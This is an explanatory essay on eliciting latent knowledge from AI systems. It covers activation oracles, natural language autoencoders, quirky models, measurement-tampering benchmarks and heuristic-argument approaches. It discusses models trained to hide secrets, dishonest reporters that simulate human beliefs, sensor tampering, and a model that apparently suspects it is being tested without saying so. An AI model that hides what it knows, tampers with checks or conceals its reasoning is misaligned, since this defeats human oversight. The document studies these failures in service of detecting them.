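A reporter doesn't need a canonical dictionary. In the gem example, adding up "gem", "diamond" and "ruby" in the absorbing dictionary gives the right answer to "Is it a gem?" for all 100 passages, and so does "gem" alone in the layered one. A reporter trained directly on the activations doesn't have to choose between the two dictionaries. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down completely into components, but has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety work such as monitoring and investigating misbehaviour. Much of that work can proceed without a complete list of components.

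Without a natural grain, researchers lose a way to check the reporter. Suppose a predictor represents the appearance of a diamond on the video as *v*, the diamond itself as *d* and a theft as *t*, where the three are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Its activations are *v* + *d* when the forecast video shows a real diamond and *v* + *t* when it shows a perfect fake after a theft. When a thief takes the diamond in plain view, none of the three is present. An honest reporter reads along *d* and a dishonest one reads along *v*, but they agree on every case that people can label.

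Suppose also that 99% of the videos that show a diamond are genuine. A dictionary with room for only one feature here will learn something very close to *v* + *d*, and people who look at the feature's strongest examples will call it "diamond". Its similarity to both the honest reporter's direction and the dishonest one's is about 0.71, which passes the threshold of 0.7 that these studies use for a match. The dictionary therefore appears to confirm whichever reporter the owner has.

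A larger dictionary could give the fakes a separate feature, *v* + *t*. This would expose the difference between the reporters, because the dishonest one's direction would match both features and the honest one's would match only *v* + *d*. But fakes are rare, so training for average accuracy may add features for more common details first, such as the lighting. The owner can't tell from the list of features whether the dictionary is fine enough yet to separate the fakes. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starts would not help, because *v* + *d* is common and would probably reappear every time.

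## Tests of systems that put a network's activations into words

Researchers now train language models to describe the activations of another model, called the target, in ordinary language. Such a describer is a small working version of the reporter. Its answers may translate the target's internal state, or they may be plausible guesses.

### Feeding activations to a second model

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the approach in 2024 and called it LatentQA. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they had a commercial language model write prompts that gave the target model a persona or goal, and questions and answers about each prompt. They then trained a second model to give those answers using the target's activations.

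Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of tasks. They build an activation oracle as follows:

1. Run the target on a text, and save its activations from one layer at one or more positions.
2. Write a prompt for the describer with the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the describer's second layer, add each saved activation at its placeholder.
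4. Train the describer to give the correct answer.

If *h* is the describer's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the saved one, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), then *v* is rescaled to (0, 5) and the describer continues with the sum, (3, 9).

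The describer starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions from LatentQA, and others are yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. In about 600,000 of the examples, the describer has to produce the words just before or after the saved activations. These need no human labels because the answers are already in the text.

For a harder test, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained to use knowledge they deny having, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Some of these models give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from models altered in this way, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On models that follow hidden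 instructions, it scored 59% against 52%.

Cywiński and colleagues got their best results without reading activations, by starting a sentence such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of the three types of secret.

### Answering without the activations

A describer could also do well by working out what text the target was reading and answering from the describer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

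The first tests used six kinds of fact from earlier studies, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A describer trained on LatentQA's data averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer. The same model also scored 64% when given the input text and the question but no activations. With a second model, Ministral, the describer scored 61% and the text-only version scored 68%. These tests therefore can't show that a describer learns anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

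Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the input text from the activations, a method called text inversion, and had a model answer questions from the reconstruction. This approach did at least as well as the describer on four of the six kinds of fact.

The researchers trained targets on biographies of imaginary people to separate the describer's knowledge from the target's. In one version, each person's attributes matched what their name would suggest. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

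| What the target had learned | Text only | Describer trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The describer's advantage in the first row may come from its training to give short answers, because the scoring counted only the first 20 or so words. When the name no longer revealed the answer, the describer almost always failed. When the attributes were shuffled, its answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so they seem to have come from associations the describer already had.

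Li and colleagues then did the reverse and taught the invented biographies to the describer but not to the target. A faithful describer would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the answer from the biographies 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since the enlarged set of biographies had at most ten values for each attribute.

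A describer that relies on text inversion works like a human simulator, but it simulates its own reading of the text rather than a person's, so its mistakes will differ from the owner's. Both kinds of simulator will miss anything the target has learned that the text doesn't reveal. Ordinary tests rarely expose this problem because a describer that began as a copy of the target shares most of the target's knowledge.

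### The same words in different states

The strongest evidence of privileged information comes from cases where the text stays the same but the target model's internal state changes. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, received identical text, and a describer gave a different answer for each. Text inversion, where the describer reconstructs the input text from the activations, can't explain these differences.

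Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also repeated the test with shuffled biographies. Their oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained describers of the open models. The oracles were never given the biographies, so they must have got some of this information from the activations. The low scores may partly be due to the target models, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

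Results are worse when the difference in state arises naturally. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model logic and arithmetic puzzles, some of them missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about the incomplete puzzles. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and wrongly reported missing information in more than half of the complete ones.

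The activations for such short phrases may not have encoded that a fact was missing, in which case no system could have read that from them. But the oracle didn't indicate that it couldn't tell. For another puzzle, about ice cubes in a frying pan, it described the model as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond.

Jakkli and colleagues suggest that planted secrets may be easier to read because training a model to keep one secret may add much the same signal to its activations whatever the input. They found that oracles were very good at detecting artificial signals of this kind. There is no reason to expect a predictor's knowledge of one particular theft to appear so consistently.

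Better training has improved activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They then trained the oracle to answer the question from the activations of the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, though it still often invented details.

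The researchers also asked the same question ten times and kept only the answers that at least eight attempts agreed on. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases. The method filters out guesses that vary, but a human simulator would pass because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Training on reconstruction

All these oracles learn from questions whose answers someone or something can supply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with a pair of models. The first turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the second turns *z* back into an activation *R*(*z*). Training reduces the average of

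‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

so a text scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Anthropic, where the method originated, explains that researchers use reconstruction because they can't directly check whether a description is accurate. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This looks promising for the vault, because the owner doesn't need to know whether a theft took place. If the predictor's activations differ between a real diamond and a perfect fake, they can be reconstructed better from a text that distinguishes the two. But the reward doesn't depend on what the words mean. The pair could write "bright diamond" for the real one and "dull diamond" for the fake, and rebuild both activations perfectly without making the owner suspect a theft.

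Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, which reduced the quality of reconstruction only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a code like "dull diamond" would survive translation. The way training begins discourages such codes. Both models first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the original text and imagined what a model reading it would be thinking about. The words therefore start with their ordinary meanings, but they describe what a reader of the text would infer.

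Editing a description tests its meaning more directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In the vault, changing "dull" to "bright" might remove the thief's phone call to a dealer from the forecast, which would show what "dull" meant.

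Better reconstruction does not guarantee more accurate descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four describers that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the describers' claims. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. For a sentence that gave the real name behind a stage name, one description correctly mentioned a real name but gave several invented ones.

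These percentages measure agreement with the text. If a description correctly reported something the target had inferred, this test could count it as unsupported. The figures are a good reason to distrust details about the input, but they don't measure how often the describers are wrong about the target's conclusions.

Lek and colleagues also identify information that reconstruction doesn't reward. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the best single guess. Lek and colleagues therefore give the second model a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and train it to remove the noise, which "east or west" does help with. In tests on three models, this kept most of the gains in usefulness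 and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a reader could have inferred the knowledge that Qwen3-8B failed to express.

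Accuracy about the period of a book rose over the first 100 training steps and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the period may contribute too little to the reconstruction to be kept in a short description.

They also added a final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify from the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate about the text, but they less often mentioned concepts that researchers had inserted into the activations. Other scores, including the one for secret words, did not fall much. Because the inserted concepts were in the activations but not in the text, the drop in mentions is a small practical example of the risk in training a reporter on what people can check.

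### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than interpreting activations. Bauer and colleagues accept that reading this reasoning often gives the same insight as an oracle. But a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading what models write out.

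Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a conversation was a test without writing so. They sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions of the model's activations referred to a test. On ten of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses were counted, and on seven of those ten the written responses never mentioned the suspicion. The researchers rewrote the prompts in 11 sets to look more realistic, and in every set the rate fell or stayed the same.

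The descriptions can also miss things. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions revealed that suspicion, probably because the 50 sampled positions didn't include the relevant passage. The researchers use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

Describers are less useful for explaining why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected model behaviours and found their causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation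 oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve the agent's predictions over those it made from the transcript alone.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. This is a problem for the plan to ask a reporter why the diamond looks safe, because the answer has to connect the picture on the screen to its cause.

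### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can also test simpler reporters on models whose output doesn't reveal what they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". For example, when "Bob" is in the prompt, a model trained on addition problems accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 45 + 32 = 87 as true.

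They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. The main measure was

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best probes recovered 75% of the gap. Since the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, this is a score of about 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. A detector that looked for unusual patterns of activations told Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, though later tests of such detectors gave mixed results.

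So a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a simple probe can often find the right one. But the training data made this easier than it would be in the vault, because Alice's labels were true and a probe that read Bob's answer instead would have got many of them wrong. The vault's owner has no labels that the human simulator would get wrong.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the owner's situation. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". Other code might force the shininess and word measurements to give the expected results before a robber replaces the diamond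 with an equally hard rock.

The researchers start with a model that predicts the measurements and try to turn it into one that detects the diamond. They have 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements indicate a diamond in about 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the diamond is missing from about 2,000 of these, and the system gets no labels showing which ones.

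A reporter that reads only the predicted measurements makes no mistakes on the trusted programs, but it can't distinguish the 2,000 fakes from the 8,000 real diamonds. It therefore scores 0.5 on the main test, which measures how often a reporter ranks a real diamond above a fake. When Roger and colleagues trained the model on the true labels, it learned to detect the diamond easily. Without those labels, their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible score.

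A perfect score on the trusted programs would show that a reporter can express what the model knows about them, but a human simulator would get the same score. Tests with planted secrets give better evidence, because a describer that only reconstructs the text fails them. But a describer could read a secret word from the activations and still answer "Is this statement true?" with what people believe, because the labels for such questions came from people's beliefs.

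Even a high score on the fakes would leave some doubt about what the reporter detects. The final test by Roger and colleagues excluded programs in which the diamond was safe but some measurement would have indicated a diamond anyway, so a reporter could do well by detecting tampering rather than the diamond itself. They accept either kind of detector because both remove the incentive to tamper. With a tampering detector, though, the owner would lose some plans that interfere with a sensor but keep the diamond safe.

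## What the cases imply about whether the problem can be solved

A general solution requires that an honest reporter exists, that it is practical to train and run, that training produces it rather than a dishonest one, and that people can tell it is honest. The difficult cases cast doubt on different requirements, so no single case shows that the problem is unsolvable.

### What each kind of failure rules out

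Costly translation is mainly a problem for training, where a penalty on length or time can favour the human simulator. The breaker's examples usually start by describing an honest reporter. In the Game of Life example, anyone can write down the translator's steps, so the example can't show that no translator exists.

The penalties are hard to repair, though. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for relying on things the predictor infers late. The predictor infers the theft before it infers what the whole video will show, so the direct translator could stop earlier than the human simulator. The breaker replies with a thief who first rigs the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as either the owner's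 belief or the diamond's fate is settled is faster than the direct translator, but it is wrong whenever the thief takes the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues would accept a penalty that makes honesty take the least computation on only some questions. If translating saved enough computation on those questions, the best-scoring reporter would contain a direct translator, even if it didn't always use it. They hoped to find a way to extract that translator.

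Ill-defined translation limits which questions people can usefully ask, but it isn't a counterexample under the rules of the game. For example, a proof that nobody can say whether a half-replaced diamond is the same diamond would not show whether a reporter can detect a theft.

Rival translations cast doubt on the last item on the list, because the owner of an honest reporter might be unable to tell that it was honest. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and the direct translator and the human simulator will both give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor's own model keeps diamonds in place, while the human simulator searches for a story that people will find consistent. In a very simple network, researchers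 might find one neuron for the diamond at each time, with a strong connection between them. Consistency would be evidence of honesty if it came from that connection, but not if the reporter had searched for consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but they couldn't say exactly what a "reason" is.

### Can a limited set of labels be enough?

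An argument from 2022 aims to show that no automatic method could find trustworthy reporters from a limited set of easy examples. Suppose that such a method exists. People give it a predictor and correct labels for the easy cases, and it returns a reporter with two guarantees:

- **Safety.** The reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- **Generalisation.** It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy ones.

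Since every yes is correct, people can add the new case to their labels and run the method again, with a new predictor if they need one. Each round adds at least one case, so if a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only when no cases are left. People could then settle all the other cases starting from only the easy ones.

The proposers conclude that no such method exists, though they don't have a formal proof. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To identify which change matters, a reporter seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, but the labels covered only plain facts. A reporter that gives no answer in such cases would need the same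 information to recognise them.

Several replies weaken the argument. One is that a process can improve forever without covering everything. For example, a classifier that can judge essays of up to 100,000 characters could learn to judge essays that are one character longer and end in a space, by deleting the space. It could then learn to handle two extra spaces, and so on. It would gain new cases in every round but never learn to judge an ordinary essay of 200,000 characters.

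The process also depends on perfect safety. If each round added one label with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all the labels were right would be about 37% after 1,000 rounds and 0.005% after 10,000.

The most damaging reply is that the argument starts from cases where the question has a clear answer, but gets its absurd conclusion from cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. "Is the dog healthy?" may be unclear for a mirror-image dog, but "Will it survive on ordinary dog food?" is clear, and a good predictor could forecast the answer. The proposers point out that an owner who had never heard of molecular mirror images wouldn't think to ask. This limits what a reporter can do for people, but it doesn't show that the reporter would answer dishonestly.

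These replies don't refute a simpler point about information, which is that two possible worlds can agree on every label and still differ in some unlabelled case. No method can be certain of that case from the labels alone. But the reporter also has access to the predictor's computation. If that computation differs between the two worlds, the reporter can use the difference. If it doesn't, the predictor doesn't distinguish the worlds either, and a wrong answer reflects the predictor's ignorance. The labels therefore need to contain only enough information to fix the meaning of the words, not the facts about a hidden theft. Ordinary machine learning often extracts that much from a finite set of examples, though without a guarantee.

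### Looking for the reason behind a correlation

The Alignment Research Center's test of whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason does not use the translator. The Game of Life provides a small example of how such a test could work.

Two sensors, A and B, lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart, and each fires when its own cell is alive. Suppose each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of steps. The observed rate is 0.01%, 100 times higher. The people watching guess that some object travels from A to B. They call it a glider but don't know what it is made of.

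A predictor is then trained to reproduce the readings. Internally, it fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. A glider moves one cell every four steps and takes exactly 100 steps to get from A to B.

A rough calculation shows how much of the pattern gliders could explain:

1. A glider fills a 3 by 3 block with five live cells and four dead ones. The chance that a particular block starts out with a particular glider shape is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%.
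2. A glider cycles through four shapes, each with five live cells. For any given step, there are therefore 20 starting arrangements that would put one of its live cells on sensor A.
3. If nothing got in the way, gliders would produce the pattern on about 20 × 0.00066% = 0.013% of steps.
4. Other live cells destroy many gliders. If all 16 cells around the block have to be dead at the start, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁶ or 18.5%, the rate falls to about 0.0024%.

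The original example gives a rough figure of 0.004%. The exact number depends on how you treat the debris, but all these estimates are at least 24 times the rate for independent sensors.

The calculation is what researchers call a heuristic argument rather than a proof, because it treats cells as independent unless there is a specific reason not to. It still gives a test for new cases. When B fires 100 steps after A, a computer can check whether a glider's five cells appeared in the predictor's grid and whether the path stayed clear. This test doesn't require anyone to translate "glider" into cells or to know that cells exist.

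The test can be too strict, like the version for the vault, which flagged an ingenious defence. For example, the explanation may not apply to a glider produced by a glider gun, because it assumed that the glider was there at the start.

The problem of how finely to divide reasons also comes up again. Any new case has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from the sensors. A glider explanation restricted to grids without that combination would explain almost all the training data but not the new case, so no new case would ever pass. Preferring simple explanations might prevent this.

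The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: define heuristic arguments formally, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a given explanation. Finding the explanations looked like the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to think it was feasible.

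### Primes and their impostors

The checking step might fail even with a good explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether two quite different mechanisms could produce the same output with no efficient way to tell which one produced it. The closest example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, and *n* passes if *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail within a few attempts, but rare ones called Carmichael numbers pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since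 its only prime factor is itself.

Suppose people had only this test and took "prime" to mean whatever passes it. A random search would nearly always give them a real prime. Now suppose they ask for a number above 3 that passes the test and is a multiple of 3. No such number is prime, so every answer will be a composite number that passes the test, starting with 561. The search can find a Carmichael number like 561 just by checking these conditions, without using the definition of a Carmichael number.

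The vault would have the same problem if the predictor's forecast of a reassuring video worked like the Fermat test. A search for good-looking plans could then find tampering even though nothing in the predictor distinguished tampering from safety. No training method could produce an honest reporter, because no efficient one would exist, and studying the network's internal workings wouldn't help either.

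This may not be a failure to elicit knowledge, because the predictor arguably doesn't know about the theft. If so, the case doesn't meet the third condition for a counterexample. Christiano is wary of dismissing it on those grounds, because "knowledge" is still so vague and the owner would lose the diamond either way.

Primes turned out to be distinguishable from composites like 561. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, checks for a square root of 1 that couldn't exist if the number were prime. When *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 on division by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves 1, as it would if 561 were prime. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 also leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime.

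Christiano knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method can efficiently tell apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. It would be a striking claim about every possible circuit, and exceptions are hard to search for without a precise definition of "distinct". Even if a better test exists, it may be hard to find. People had the Fermat test for primes for centuries before they had a fast, reliable way to exclude the composite numbers that pass it, and nobody has a general method for turning a flawed test into a reliable one.

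If the claim is false, any solution would have to use something special about tampering. People might make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. They might also show that a system can tamper successfully only by trying to. The part that chooses the plan would then have to represent the difference between tampering and protecting the diamond, even if the predictor doesn't. Christiano found neither idea fully convincing. The analogy with primes may also be too pessimistic, since a predictor that models thieves, cameras and diamonds in detail has much more internal structure to examine than a single arithmetic test does.

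### Do all surprising patterns have reasons?

Searching for explanations also means assuming that they exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from their output.

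Take a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none did would be roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about 1,024 of them to give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

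The conjecture is that some efficient checking program can recognise all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short piece of advice, and it has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice is weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The same kind of estimate gives it about a 37% chance of having the property. Because of that chance, the checker may have to accept the circuit even when it lacks the property.

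If the checker could never make such mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the original conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Given that assumption, evidence against a stronger version would also be evidence against the original.

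The probability estimate depends on another conjecture, that random reversible circuits are practically indistinguishable from random rearrangements. Hilton accepts that if many random circuits had the property, having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and the no-coincidence conjecture would have to be abandoned.

Cryptographers use a related assumption for a different purpose. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues show how one could build obfuscators, programs that scramble other programs without changing what they do, from reversible circuits. With a strong enough obfuscator, nobody could efficiently learn anything from the scrambled code except its outputs. This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence conjecture, because a short explanation of the scrambled program could exist, perhaps as a record of how someone scrambled it, even if nobody could feasibly find it from the scrambled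 code.

In a recent overview, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center treats obfuscation as a serious barrier in the worst case, but still relies on the conjecture about random circuits. The researcher notes that most cryptographers believe strong obfuscation is possible. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The researcher instead proposes watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. Developers should be able to do this because they control the training, but it wouldn't help someone who receives only the finished model.

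### How much the worst case should count

A real predictor may contain none of these obstacles. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the messiness of real networks will make honesty easier to train, though they accept that it may delay the problem. They imagine a method that works on a clean Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters. On a messy network, it might keep working up to 10¹², because most of the parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model of the world. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if models doubled in size every year, the method would last about ten years longer. The extra time would be valuable, but developers would need to notice when the method stopped working.

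Some researchers expect correct translation to come more or less by default. They think a reporter trained on easy questions will keep answering honestly on harder ones, because the predictor has already computed the answers and the reporter will naturally learn to read them off. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, and it has some support from the success of simple probes on deliberately misleading models. But ordinary truth probes nearly failed on flattery, which is a reason not to rely on it. Other optimists expect weaker AI systems, whose work people can follow, to help find a solution before stronger ones arrive.

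A method with a worst-case counterexample can also be useful in combination with others. Christiano and colleagues would, if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reported tampering. If each of five reporters had an independent 50% chance of exposing a particular theft, at least one would do so 97% of the time. But all five might have learned to simulate people, and would then fail together. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly break down for large models that had learned to run their own optimisation.

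In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views. The later figure of 20% concerned only the claim about distinguishable mechanisms, so it doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic about the whole problem. A researcher who left the Alignment Research Center in January 2025 recalled that colleagues usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and was more doubtful than they were.

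That researcher's main worry was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and the network only stores the result. An explanation must be able to take such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Nobody had a principled way to decide which facts an explanation could take as given. A member of the organisation replied, agreeing that any realistic use of the method would have to deal with this.

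The recent overview suggests a partial answer. Researchers can learn about the world from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool them, and closely analyse only the network, because it might have been optimised to do so. In principle, this separates the two sources of behaviour, though the author says the organisation has spent very little time on the details.

The search for abnormal reasons has become a low priority. According to the same overview, nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't explain how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

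The organisation now focuses on explaining why networks perform well at all. It has an algorithm that often estimates the average output of a simple network from its weights more efficiently than running the network on samples. The algorithm works for typical random weights, but training produces highly structured ones. The author admits that they don't yet fully understand, in even one non-trivial example, how to identify such structure and use it to correct the estimate, and says that continued failure to find an example would be "a huge red flag".
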